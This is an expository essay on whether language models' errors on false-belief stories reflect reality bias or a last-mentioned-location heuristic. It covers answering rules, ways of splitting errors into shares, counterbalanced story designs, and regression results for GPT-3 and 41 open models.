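# Recency and last-mentioned-location heuristics as an alternative to reality bias in language models

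## Why a true-location answer has two explanations

Developmental psychologists devised the false belief task to find out at what age children understand that a person can believe something untrue. In the task, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and then someone else moves it. The person taking the test says where the first character thinks the object is, or where that character will look for it. The right answer is the original place, because the character doesn't know the object was moved. Researchers now also give written versions of the task to language models.

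When the story has only two locations, a model that answers wrongly will usually name the object's real location. The model may be answering from what is true and ignoring what the character missed, which is roughly what psychologists suspect three-year-olds do. But in the usual version of the story, the real location is also the last one mentioned, so a program that just repeated the last location would make the same mistake.

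### One story in two versions

For *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote a set of such stories for GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. In one of them, Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes in. Sean goes to the kitchen, and while he is away Anna moves the book from the box to the basket. Sean returns and wants to keep reading, and the passage ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the".

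The box is the start location. Sean put the book there and, because he missed the move, still believes it is there. The basket is the true location, where the book is when the story ends (Trott and colleagues call it the End location). A story in which the character misses the move is a false-belief item. The matching true-belief item has the same people, places and move, but Sean watches Anna move the book before he goes to the kitchen, so the right completion is "basket". From here on, "belief tracking" means answering from what Sean saw or heard, which gives the right completion in both versions.

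Both false-belief and true-belief items are necessary. Bloom and German (2000) restate the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that when a character's belief is true, an observer can predict what the character will do from the state of the world, without considering the character's mind. Only false-belief items can detect this strategy, while true-belief items detect observers who have learned to always answer with the first hiding place in stories of this kind.

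### Reality bias and the curse of knowledge

Wimmer and Perner published the original experiment in 1983. As *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells it, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is at the playground. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. According to the 1983 abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, when the four- to six-year-olds erred, they had forgotten the first location in only about 20% of cases, so most of those who erred remembered where the chocolate had been but still pointed to where it was.

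Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, stress that three-year-olds do not choose between the two locations at random. Their errors lean towards the object's current location, which the children themselves know. Reality bias is this tendency to answer with what is true when asked what someone believes, regardless of where the text mentions the truth.

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of someone who knows a fact to overestimate others' knowledge of it. It is one proposed cause of reality bias, which is a pattern in the answers. Keeping the two terms apart is helpful, though some writers treat them as synonyms, as an abstract for the AAP Conference (2026) does. The curse of knowledge also extends well beyond stories about hidden objects. It can be too weak to change an answer and still show up in a finer measurement, as it does in adults according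 to *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007).

Researchers dispute whether the curse of knowledge explains the children's errors. Ghrear and colleagues describe two rival views. One is that three-year-olds have no concept of a mind misrepresenting the world, and the other is that they have the concept but lack the memory, language or self-control to apply it. Evidence from outside the moved-object story favours the curse of knowledge. *Children Are Cursed* reports an experiment in which children aged three to five judged whether a puppet called Percy knew what was hidden inside various toys, some of which he had looked inside. Children who knew the contents overestimated Percy's knowledge, but children who did not know them did not underestimate it, so the children were not simply projecting their own state of mind onto the puppet. Ghrear and colleagues also report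 that, among children of the same ages, false belief performance correlated with hindsight bias, the habit of thinking one knew it all along, even after controlling for age, language ability and inhibitory control.

The toy experiment has no second location and no order of events, so its result cannot come from children always naming the last place mentioned. It therefore gives some support to the idea that children are pulled towards known facts. A language model's wrong answer on the Sean story lacks this support, because the model could also have reached it by naming the last place mentioned.

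### The confound

The ambiguity comes from one sentence in the story, "Anna moves the book from the box to the basket." English usually puts the origin of a move before its destination, and the destination is the book's true location. The story doesn't mention either container again, so "basket" is both the last-mentioned location and the true one.

Other versions of the story have the same structure. Maxi's mother puts the chocolate into the green cupboard just before he comes home. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a variant in which Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and Anne then puts it under the couch. This structure can arise without any carelessness by the writer, because a story that reports events in order will tend to finish with where things ended up.

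Two imaginary readers could give the same answers for different reasons. One understands the story but is drawn to the object's true location. The other doesn't understand the story and follows the last-mention rule, answering with whichever candidate location the text named most recently. (Recency is the broader term for any tendency to give later text more weight.) Asked about Sean, both wrongly say "basket". Both say "basket" again on the true-belief item, where it is correct. If each always followed its habit, both would score zero on the false-belief items and 100% on the true-belief items. Adding more stories with the same order of mention would not separate their scores.

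Hu and colleagues argue that quite different computations can produce the same answer. They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a mark on its own forehead. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot would also pass. Their concern is mainly with undeserved success, and *False-Belief Tasks*, an online guide to building false-belief stories, gives a rule for such cases, which is that an item a shortcut can solve is no evidence of belief tracking. The same logic applies to failure, so an error that a shortcut can produce is no evidence of reality bias.

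### Reading an answer from word probabilities

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. To test a model on the Sean story, a researcher feeds in the passage up to "the book is in the" and looks up the probabilities of "box" and "basket".

Suppose they are 0.30 and 0.15. The remaining 0.55 belongs to other words ("kitchen", "other", "same") and drops out of the comparison. The standard summary is the log-odds, the log-probability of the start location minus the log-probability of the true location:

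log-odds = log p(box) − log p(basket) = log 0.30 − log 0.15 ≈ 0.69

The value is positive when the model assigns a higher probability to the start location, negative when it assigns a higher probability to the true location, and zero when the two probabilities are equal. Swapping the two probabilities would give −0.69.

Models often break a word into several fragments, so Trott and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the fragments. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who tested 17 models with downloadable parameters, also correct for words that begin alike, so that the probability of "basket" doesn't include the probability of "basketball". The location with the higher probability counts as the model's answer.

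Forcing a choice between two words might overstate the accuracy of a model that would otherwise have said something else. Trott and colleagues checked this by letting GPT-3 produce its most probable next word. It was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 74.5% under the two-word comparison, so the scoring method made little difference for that model. For systems that reason at length before replying, researchers more often score the written answers.

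Log-odds carry more information than a count of right and wrong answers. If a change to the story lowers the log-odds of the correct answer from 2.0 to 0.4, the model still answers correctly, but it has shifted towards the true location. The drop measures the direction and size of that shift but doesn't identify its cause.

### Why recent words might weigh more

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each layer, a transformer updates its representation of a word through attention, which mixes in information from earlier words using weights computed afresh for each text. Some designs make these weights depend on distance. One of them, ALiBi, subtracts a fixed penalty from an earlier word's score for every step between it and the current position, so the word's weight is proportional to exp(s − m·d), where s is its relevance, d its distance and m the penalty per step. If two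 words are equally relevant but one is 30 steps further back, the nearer word gets exp(30m) times as much weight, or about 4.5 times as much when m is 0.05. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that any scheme favouring nearby text shifts influence towards later words, and that the shift persists through a stack of layers.

Not every design has such a penalty. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) assumes that a plain transformer has no built-in preference for nearby words. But a model can learn one in training. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, learned a distance penalty much like ALiBi's. Transformers also have an opposing tendency to favor early words. Each word can draw only on the words before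 it, so early words feed into everything that follows and gain influence with each layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) concludes that the balance between these two effects does not simply rise or fall with distance.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) slid a ten-word window along a text and estimated how much each position contributed to next-word prediction in four small or older models. Recent positions contributed most, increasingly so in deeper layers, and scrambling the words barely changed this pattern. These models therefore have a recency effect that depends little on meaning.

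These results don't by themselves show that models follow a last-mention rule. In the Sean story, the last words before the blank, "is in the", indicate that a place comes next but not which one. "Box" and "basket" are much further back, outside a ten-word window, and Rahimi and colleagues found less recency for content words such as these than for function words such as "in" and "the". The two candidates in "from the box to the basket" are also only three words apart, so the penalty used above favors the later one by only about 16%. If models do follow a last-mention rule, a learned habit seems a more likely source than distance itself. In ordinary prose, the latest statement about where something is tends to be the current one, and a model could easily learn this from its training text.

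### Different failures and different repairs

The two explanations predict different answers when the true fact comes early and the false belief comes late. Suppose an incident report opens by recording that last night's backup went to server B and closes with an email from a manager who believes it went to server A. If a model is asked where the manager believes the backup went, reality bias produces "B", which is wrong, and the last-mention rule produces "A", which is right only because the belief was mentioned last. If the model is asked where the backup actually is, reality bias produces the correct answer, "B", and the last-mention rule produces "A", which would send an engineer to the wrong server. If the model follows the last-mention rule, a developer who had diagnosed reality bias from Sally-Anne stories would be watching for errors about the manager's belief instead of errors about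 the backup's location.

There is some independent evidence of both faults in language models. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used pairs of statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", in either order. Models without instruction training failed on the question about the cup's real colour, and the researchers attribute that failure to recency. A bias towards the truth would have helped on that question. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) provides evidence of such a bias. It gave models statements of the form "I believe that p" and asked about the belief, and some models replied by checking whether p was true. The prompt contained only one statement and no rival candidate, so word order could not have determined the answer.

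The pull towards known facts also appears in recent models. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play game characters who were present when someone revealed an object's location but could not hear or understand what was said. Across 11 models with downloadable parameters, the characters used this information at a rate 72 percentage points above a baseline for guessing. Five of six proprietary models rarely did so, and Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, found no such bias in GPT-5. Zhang's baseline comes from paired scenes that differ only in the hidden fact. This controls for guessing but does not compare a location given early in the scene with one given late.

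The two explanations also call for different fixes. Steele and colleagues addressed recency by putting a few worked examples before the question, and the models then answered correctly about both the belief and the real colour. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* suggests going further by designing models without positional bias. Zhang addressed the curse of knowledge by showing the model only what the character observes, which stopped it from attributing its own knowledge to the character. *PICTURE* (2026) keeps the full story and has the model first list which events the character knows about and which it doesn't.

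An intervention that corrects a model's answers is still weak evidence of what caused the errors. Cutting the text down to what Sean saw removes the sentence in which Anna moves the book. That sentence gives the book's true location, which is also the last location mentioned, so removing it would help a model biased toward either. Ending the prompt with a reminder that Sean had put the book in the box better separates the two explanations. The reminder should do little for a model drawn to the true location, but it would lead a model that follows word order to answer correctly only because the box was mentioned last.

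## What each answering rule predicts

A closing reminder can make the box the last-mentioned location in the Sean story. Rewording one sentence can do the same without adding text. "Anna moves the book from the box to the basket" ends on the true location, while "Anna moves the book into the basket from the box" ends on the start location. Both sentences report the same event, so a person following the story would give the same answer after either. A model may or may not, depending on how it arrives at its answers, and five simple rules cover most of the possibilities.

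### Five rules and four kinds of item

The Sean story introduced belief tracking, reality bias and the last-mention rule. Under the first-mention rule, a model answers with the location the text names first, and under guessing, it answers with each location half the time. A language model could plausibly follow rules about word order, because *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that models look up facts in a prompt by their order of mention.

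The table below shows the answer each rule gives when the story names the true location last and when it names the start location last. It assumes the other location is named first in each case. The answers in the belief-tracking row are the correct ones.

| Rule | False belief, true location last | False belief, start location last | True belief, true location last | True belief, start location last |
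|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | start | start | true | true |
| Reality bias | true | true | true | true |
| Last mention | true | start | true | start |
| First mention | start | true | start | true |
| Guessing | half each | half each | half each | half each |

Reality bias and the last-mention rule predict the same answer whenever the true location is mentioned last, as it is in the usual story. They predict different answers only when the start location is mentioned last. On a false-belief item, the last-mention rule then gives the right answer by luck, while reality bias still gives the wrong one. On a true-belief item, the last-mention rule gives the wrong answer. For example, if Sean watches Anna move the book into the basket from the box and the model says Sean thinks the book is in the box, reality bias can't explain the error, because it predicts the basket.

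The first-mention rule is easy to overlook because it gets the usual false-belief items right. In a sample story from *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018), the milk is in the fridge, Sally leaves the kitchen, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. In the paper's answer key, Sally will look in the "first" location if she missed the move and the "second" if she saw it. The story names each location once, so the first location in time is also the first in the text. A model that always named the first-mentioned location would therefore score 100% on questions about Sally's false beliefs and 0% on questions about her true ones.

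### Splitting the errors into shares

Real models are unlikely to follow one rule all the time. Suppose a researcher gives a model many false-belief stories in both orders. Let a be the share of answers that name the true location when the true location comes last, and b the share that name it when the start location comes last. Suppose also that each answer comes from belief tracking, the last-mention rule or reality bias, in proportions T, L and R that are the same for both orders.

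When the true location comes last, reality bias and the last-mention rule both produce it. When the start location comes last, only reality bias does. So:

a = R + L

b = R

The three proportions add up to 1, which gives:

reality-bias share R = b

last-mention share L = a − b

tracking share T = 1 − a

A hypothetical model with a = 0.90 and b = 0.50 has a reality-bias share of 0.50, a last-mention share of 0.40 and a tracking share of 0.10. A researcher who used only the usual order would see just a 90% error rate, which could come from 90% reality bias, 90% last mention, or any mix of the two that totals 90%.

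The order gap, a − b, is the model's accuracy when the right answer is mentioned last minus its accuracy when the other location is mentioned last. On false-belief items, the right answer is the start location. The invented model is right 50% of the time when the start location comes last and 10% of the time when the true location does, a gap of 0.40. On true-belief items, the right answer is the true location. The model should get all of these items right when the true location comes last and 60% of them when the start location does, so the gap should again be 0.40.

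True-belief items also help measure guessing, which the three-way split leaves out. If a share G of the answers are guesses split evenly between the two locations, half of them name the true location in either order, which adds G/2 to both a and b. Suppose the invented model scored 90% and 50% on the true-belief items, instead of 100% and 60%. The shares that fit all four numbers would then be 0.40 reality bias, 0.40 last mention, 0.20 guessing and no belief tracking, so the 10% of false-belief items it got right in the usual order would all be guesses.

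The share of true-location answers on true-belief items, minus the share on false-belief items with the same order of mention, should depend only on what the character saw. Of the five rules, only belief tracking depends on that. Here the difference is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.

A more serious problem is that a model may add several influences together and report whichever location the total favors, rather than pick one rule per answer. Suppose belief tracking adds 0.8 to the log-odds of the start location on every false-belief item, reality bias subtracts 1.0, and recency adds 0.5 when the start location comes last and subtracts 0.5 when the true location does. The total is +0.3 in the first case and −0.7 in the second. The model then always names the last-mentioned location, so a = 1 and b = 0, and the algebra assigns every answer to the last-mention rule even though recency is the weakest of the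 three influences.

The log-odds describe this model better. Half the difference between the two totals is 0.5, the size of the recency effect. Their average, −0.2, is the lean towards the true location that remains once order cancels out. Accuracy on true-belief items would also reveal the mistake. On those items, belief tracking and reality bias both favor the true location, and the totals are −2.3 and −1.3, so the model is right every time. A model that followed the last-mention rule would get every true-belief item wrong when the start location came last.

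### Why first mention needs its own cells

If a share F of answers comes from the first-mention rule, the two orders aren't enough to separate the rules. In a story where the true location comes first and the start location last, the first-mention rule gives the true location, as reality bias does. The share b then equals R + F, and the order gap equals L − F.

Equal pulls towards the first and last mentions cancel out in the order gap. A model with R = 0.30, T = 0.30, L = 0.20 and F = 0.20 names the true location half the time in both orders, so its order gap is zero. The three-way split would put its reality bias at 0.50 and its belief tracking at 0.50, with no order effect. Adding true-belief items would show that the tracking share is really 0.30. The reality-bias share must then also be 0.30, because the order rules and guessing are each right half the time across the two orders, so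 overall accuracy is 50% only if reality bias and belief tracking are equal. But the remaining 0.40 could be equal pulls towards the first and last mentions, or entirely guesses.

The solution is to vary the first and last mentions separately, which requires naming at least one location more than once. Trott and colleagues named both locations twice in every passage. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, reused those passages and printed some of them. In one, David stores wine in the garage and grabs a drink from the fridge, and Marta later moves the wine from the garage to the fridge. Having David grab the drink before he stores the wine puts the fridge first, without affecting where the wine is. Rewording Marta's move then decides which location comes last. Leaving guesses aside, the four combinations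 have these expected shares of true-location answers on false-belief items:

| First location named | Last location named | Share of true-location answers |
|---|---|---|
| start | start | R |
| start | true | R + L |
| true | start | R + F |
| true | true | R + L + F |

The cell where the start location comes both first and last now separates reality bias from the order rules, because neither rule can produce the true location there. Subtracting that cell from the second and third rows gives L and F. Guesses spread evenly across the locations don't affect these differences, because they add the same amount to every row.

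Trott and colleagues found that naming the start location first raised GPT-3's log-odds for it, relative to the true location, by 1.32, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7. Which location was mentioned last made no significant difference. If the first-mentioned location had never also been the last-mentioned one in their stories, the same preference would have looked like a tendency to avoid the last-mentioned location.

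### A lower bound on reality bias

When a study balances the order of mention but reports only average accuracy, that average can still set a minimum for the reality-bias share.

Let A be the average accuracy on false-belief items, with each location coming first in half of them and last in half of them. Belief tracking is always right and reality bias is always wrong. The last-mention rule is right in the half where the start location comes last, the first-mention rule is right in the half where it comes first, and guessing is right half the time. So:

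A = T + (L + F + G)/2

Since all five shares add up to 1, L + F + G equals 1 − R − T. Substituting and rearranging gives:

R − T = 1 − 2A

The tracking share can't be negative, so R must be at least 1 − 2A.

The invented model with a = 0.90 and b = 0.50 has an average accuracy of 0.30, so the bound is 0.40. Its actual reality-bias share is 0.50, and the difference of 0.10 equals its tracking share. When average accuracy is one half or more, the bound is zero or negative and so of no use, although reality bias may still be present. For example, a model that split its answers equally between reality bias and belief tracking would score 50%. Some published averages are below one half, such as the 0.343 that Rivière and colleagues report for the open model Pythia 12b, averaged over its training.

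The bound assumes that the five rules account for every answer, that guesses are split evenly between the containers, and that the shares stay the same across orders. A model that assigns "basket" a higher probability than "box" does not guess evenly, so each container should be the start location equally often. If a model followed the last-mention rule only when the true location came last, and otherwise guessed, its average accuracy would be 0.25, and the bound would imply a reality-bias share of at least 0.50 even though the model had no reality bias.

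One version of the result avoids these assumptions. Suppose the model reads 100 stories, each told in both orders, and gets 60 of the 200 answers right. At most 60 stories can have a correct answer, so in at least 40% of the stories the model named the true location in both orders. Order of mention therefore can't fully explain the model's answers, although this doesn't show that the model chose the true location because it was true.

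### Last place named, last destination and present place

A model could also use the grammar of the sentence about the move, by finding the last sentence in which something moves and answering with the place after "to" or "into". In "Anna moves the book into the basket from the box", this destination rule gives the basket, even though the box is named last. The rule gives the same answers as reality bias on every item in the first table, and it would also contribute to the 1 − 2A bound. However, it uses only the form of the last move sentence, so a model could follow it without knowing where the object is.

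In Rivière and colleagues' passages, when Marta moves the wine "into the fridge from the garage", the garage is the last place named, but the fridge is both the destination and the wine's current location. Reversing the phrases therefore tests the last-mention rule but can't distinguish the destination rule from reality bias.

Adding more objects can help show whether a model is just repeating the last location mentioned. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote stories in which up to four objects move among up to four locations, then asked where one of the objects ended up. They varied which object they asked about, so the last location named could belong to a different object. Two models with about 70 billion parameters scored close to 100% at every level of complexity, which they could not have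 done by repeating the last location. But a model could still answer correctly by finding the last sentence about the object in question and giving the destination named there. The questions were also about where objects were, not about anyone's beliefs.

The same overlap occurs in conversations. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) generated dialogues in which a speaker changes their mind partway through. In their example, a customer, Alex, assumes a restaurant takes same-day bookings and then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. Six models were better at reporting what a speaker believed after such a change than before it. Nguyen and colleagues consider this consistent with both recency bias and interference, in which a new belief disrupts access to an old one. Alex's new belief is also correct, so a pull towards the truth would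 also lead a model to report it when asked what Alex believed earlier. If someone later repeated the old booking policy, that policy would become the last one mentioned, but Alex's belief would stay the same.

### Telling a story out of order

The last destination mentioned differs from the object's current location only if the story describes an earlier move last. Suppose Sean moves a book from the basket to the box, and Anna moves it back while he is in the kitchen. A chronological version ends with Anna's move, but the story could also be told out of order: "Sean has just come back from the kitchen. While he was away, Anna moved the book from the box to the basket. Before he left, Sean had moved the book from the basket to the box."

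The book is in the basket and Sean thinks it is in the box, exactly as before. The last move sentence, however, now has the box as its destination. Reversing the phrases in that sentence gives four versions:

| Order of telling | Last move sentence | Last place named | Last destination | Present place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Anna moved the book from the box to the basket | basket | basket | basket |
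| Chronological | Anna moved the book into the basket from the box | box | basket | basket |
| Out of order | Sean had moved the book from the basket to the box | box | box | basket |
| Out of order | Sean had moved the book into the box from the basket | basket | box | basket |

A model with a reality bias would answer "basket" in all four versions. A model using the last-mention rule would give the answers in the third column, and one using the destination rule would give those in the fourth. In the out-of-order versions, the destination rule gives "box", which is also the right answer about Sean, so the set also needs true-belief items. If Sean watched Anna's move before going to the kitchen, the right answer would be "basket", but the destination rule would still give "box". Also reversing the phrases in the earlier move sentence would vary the first-mentioned location.

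Shuffling the sentences of an ordinary story can change what happened, so it is not a substitute. Steele and colleagues used items in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. Swapping the two painting sentences also changes which coat goes on last, so the last colour named is the cup's true colour in either order. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, scored 0.87 on these items with an order gap of 0.28. Steele and colleagues attribute a large gap to recency, but reality bias would produce the same gap on these items. Their statements beginning "In reality" avoid this problem because moving one doesn't change the cup's colour.

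A writer who retells a story in a new order can keep the events the same by changing tenses and adding words such as "earlier". *NAREOR* (2021), a study of such retellings, gives the example of a boy called Danny who spills mustard on a new shirt and scrubs it off. The human retelling opens with the clean shirt and then explains that "it was the first time he had worn this shirt to school". One language model's version also opens with the mustard coming out, but continues in the simple past, with Danny wearing the shirt, scrubbing it and then buying it, so a reader would have to guess the true order.

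No published false belief test for language models appears to tell its stories out of order in this way, although psychologists may have run one with people. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that such tests commonly present an ordered sequence of events. The nearest precedent is a task in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) that dates events with expressions such as "yesterday" and asks questions like "Where was Julie before the park?" It tests whether a model can work out someone's location when sentence order doesn't establish the order of events, but it doesn't ask about belief.

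A model may lose track of the timeline in out-of-order stories. In *NEST* (2026), a test of video understanding, five of seven models scored zero on relations involving flashbacks. Written stories may be easier, but a researcher would still need to ask each model where the book is now. If a model wrongly says "box", a bias towards what it believes is true would also lead it to say that Sean thinks the book is in the box, which is the correct answer to the false-belief item.

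## Counterbalancing which location the story names last

Trott and colleagues varied the order of mention in the passages they gave GPT-3 by rewording two sentences in each, while keeping the main events in the same sequence. Four later studies reused the passages, so much of the evidence on order of mention depends on how well this rewording works.

### Sixteen versions of each story

Kouwenhoven and colleagues print one of the set's 12 stories in an appendix. In it, Ed comes home, puts his keys in the hall and leaves his bag in the study. Seana then arrives and moves the keys to the study. The hall is the keys' start location and the study is their true location.

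Each story has 16 versions, which come from four choices with two options each. Ed either sees Seana move the keys or misses it. The last sentence either mentions his belief ("Ed thinks the keys are in the") or only implies it ("Ed goes to get the keys from the"). The other two choices determine which location the passage names first and which it names last:

| First named | Last named | Ed's arrival | Seana's move |
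|---|---|---|---|
| hall (start) | study (true) | keys in the hall, then bag in the study | from the hall to the study |
| hall (start) | hall (start) | keys in the hall, then bag in the study | to the study from the hall |
| study (true) | study (true) | bag in the study, then keys in the hall | from the hall to the study |
| study (true) | hall (start) | bag in the study, then keys in the hall | to the study from the hall |

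Twelve stories in 16 versions make 192 passages, half of them false-belief items.

Naming each location twice lets the first and last mentions vary separately. It also prevents a model from gaining or losing by choosing the location named most often.

The last-mention rule is right on 96 of the 192 passages, as is the first-mention rule. A model that always names the true location also gets 96, so none of these strategies explains an overall accuracy well above 50%.

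The design doesn't balance the role of each place, because none of the four choices makes the study the start location. If a model gives "study" a higher probability than "hall" after "the keys are in the" for reasons unrelated to Ed, that preference will look like a pull towards the true location in all 16 versions. Such preferences may roughly cancel over 12 different pairs of places, but this isn't guaranteed.

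### How far apart the final mentions are

In Ed's story, as in Sean's, only the words "to the" separate the final mentions of the two locations. In David and Marta's story, the wine moves "out of the garage and into the fridge", so three words separate the locations.

The distance from these mentions to the blank is much longer. In the false-belief version of the Sean story with the usual order, "basket" is 22 words before the blank and "box" is 25 words before it. Swapping the phrases exchanges the two distances. In the true-belief version, Sean's trip to the kitchen comes after the move and adds ten words, so the distances are 32 and 35.

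The passages are a fair test of the last-mention rule, though not necessarily of other kinds of recency. The rule depends only on which location comes later, so it applies equally whether the locations are two words apart or two hundred. A model that followed it strictly would change its answer every time the order of the phrases was reversed.

Stories whose final mentions of the two locations are only three words apart are a poor test of a gradual preference for nearby text. With the distance penalty of 0.05 per word used earlier to illustrate attention, the location mentioned last has an advantage of 0.15 on the log scale. The swap gives that advantage to the other location, so the log-odds would change by about 0.30 if the model's output simply followed its attention weights. If the final mentions were 30 words apart, the same penalty would change the log-odds by 3.0.

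The swap also makes the sentence less natural, and the unusual order of "to the study from the hall" may add some emphasis to the hall. An effect of the swap could then come from emphasis as well as position.

### The regression on log-odds

Trott and colleagues separated the influences on GPT-3's answers by fitting a linear regression to its 192 log-odds. In simplified form, the regression is:

log-odds = baseline + k·saw + c·thinks + f·first + l·last + story adjustment + residual

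Each of the four variables is either 1 or 0. "Saw" is 1 if the character saw the move, and "thinks" is 1 if the last sentence uses that verb. "First" is 1 if the passage names the start location first, and "last" is 1 if it names it last. Each variable's coefficient is the average change in the log-odds when that variable goes from 0 to 1.

Belief tracking should make k negative, because a character who saw the move should look in the true location. The last-mention rule should make l positive, and the first-mention rule should make f positive. Reality bias has no variable of its own, because every passage gives the model enough information to work out the true location. It would lower the log-odds in every passage, as would a preference for particular words.

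The story adjustment gives each of the 12 stories its own baseline, because the model may already favor one place over the other in some pairs. It also lets k differ between stories, because some may show more clearly than others what the character missed. Without this adjustment, the regression would treat the 16 versions of a story as independent observations and overstate the certainty of the results.

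Because the set is balanced, the order coefficients are simple to interpret. The coefficient f is the average log-odds of the 96 passages that name the start location first, minus the average for the other 96. The character sees the move in half of each group, and each group is also evenly divided by the wording of the last sentence and by the last-named location, so the effects of all three factors cancel in the subtraction.

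To test whether the character's knowledge mattered, the researchers compared the fit of the regression with and without the "saw" variable. The test statistic was 18.6, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. GPT-3's log-odds moved towards the true location when the character had seen the object go there. Order of mention can't have produced this result, because each order occurs equally often in items where the character saw the move and items where the character didn't.

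### What GPT-3's order coefficients show

The first-mention coefficient, f, is 1.32, as reported earlier. Its standard error of 0.274 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.78 to 1.86, so naming the start location first multiplied its odds by somewhere between 2.2 and 6.4.

The researchers did not give the value of the last-mention coefficient, l, which was not significant, but its likely range follows from the design. Both order variables split the versions of every story in half, so their coefficients should have about the same standard error. With a standard error of 0.274, an estimate becomes significant at about ±0.54, so l was probably between −0.54 and 0.54.

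This is good evidence that GPT-3 did not follow a strict last-mention rule. If its log-odds had been +1 whenever the start location came last and −1 whenever the true location did, l would have been 2. But a gradual distance penalty might cause a change of 0.30, which is well inside the range. With a standard error of 0.274, a real effect of that size would be statistically significant only about one time in five.

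The regression also uses a single last-mention coefficient for all 192 passages. If recency affected only the false-belief items, or only the passages that end with "goes to get", the coefficient would be half the size of the effect in those passages.

The usual version of the story names the start location first, so the first-mention effect should raise GPT-3's log-odds for that location by about 0.66 (half of 1.32) relative to the average over both orders. This increase nearly doubles the odds of the start location, which is the right answer on a false-belief item. A test that used only the usual order would therefore have made GPT-3 look better at false beliefs than it was. The usual order probably concealed some of GPT-3's true-location errors, whereas a recency heuristic would make that order cause such errors.

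The cause of the first-mention effect is less clear. Rewording Ed's arrival to change which place comes first also changes whether he deals with his keys or his bag first. A model might give more weight to the object in the opening clause, and then to the place that goes with it, or it might simply prefer early words. The passages can't separate these two explanations.

### GPT-3 compared with people

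GPT-3 answered 143 of the 192 passages correctly (74.5%), while the human participants were right 82.7% of the time. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one passage, typed the missing word, and then answered two questions about where the object had been at the start and at the end.

Only 613 of these people remained in the analysis. The researchers excluded 513 for getting at least one of the two location questions wrong, and another 30 because they were not native English speakers or had typed a word other than the two locations. Before exclusions, accuracy was 55.8%. Among the people who named one of the two locations, it was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. The researchers argue that the lower figures mostly reflect inattention, since three quarters of the wrong answers to the location questions named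 neither place. That seems reasonable, but the size of the human advantage depends on who stays in the sample. GPT-3 answered both location questions correctly for 86% of items.

The regression on the human answers also included both order variables. The researchers report no coefficients for them in the article, so readers can't tell whether people share GPT-3's preference for the first-named location.

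These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from one model, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI has since deprecated. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) included the same passages in a set of six tests and reported that three smaller GPT-3 models scored between 46% and 51%. Their regression for the false belief task included only what the character knew, and they do not report an effect of order.

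### Forty-one open models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same 192 passages to 41 models with downloadable parameters. The models came from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. For each model, they computed the log-odds and fitted a regression with the same four variables as before.

Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive to what the character knew, after correcting for multiple tests. In all 14, the log-odds moved in the right direction. The 41 models averaged 56.4% accuracy. The best were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, which reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, though OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter version did worse than the one with 13 billion.

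An appendix adds seven larger models, most with at least 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, with accuracies from 57.8% to 73.4%. The researchers left out the leading closed systems, which they think may do better.

Completing a sentence may be an unfair test for models trained to follow instructions. In another appendix, the researchers retested 21 such models with the same passages, each followed by a question such as "Where does David think the wine is?" Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve. The low scores are therefore not just a result of the sentence-completion format.

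Each of the 41 regressions includes first and last mention, so each must have produced an estimate of both effects. Trott and colleagues report none of these estimates in the main text or the appendices, although they discuss the coefficient for "thinks" at length. They say they will publish their data and code, which would let anyone recover the estimates. Rivière and colleagues also include order in one of their regressions on these passages but give no coefficient for it in their main text.

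The missing estimates would be informative because we can't generalize GPT-3's lack of a significant last-mention effect to 41 other models that differ in size and training. Some might favour the last-named location and others the first, and this preference might vary with model size. The replication establishes that some open models respond to what a character knows, but not how many of them also respond to word order.

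### Balancing order without measuring it

Because the last-named location is counterbalanced, a model that only repeated it would score 50%, and its log-odds would show no effect of what the character knew. Recency therefore can't explain why 14 models were sensitive to that knowledge.

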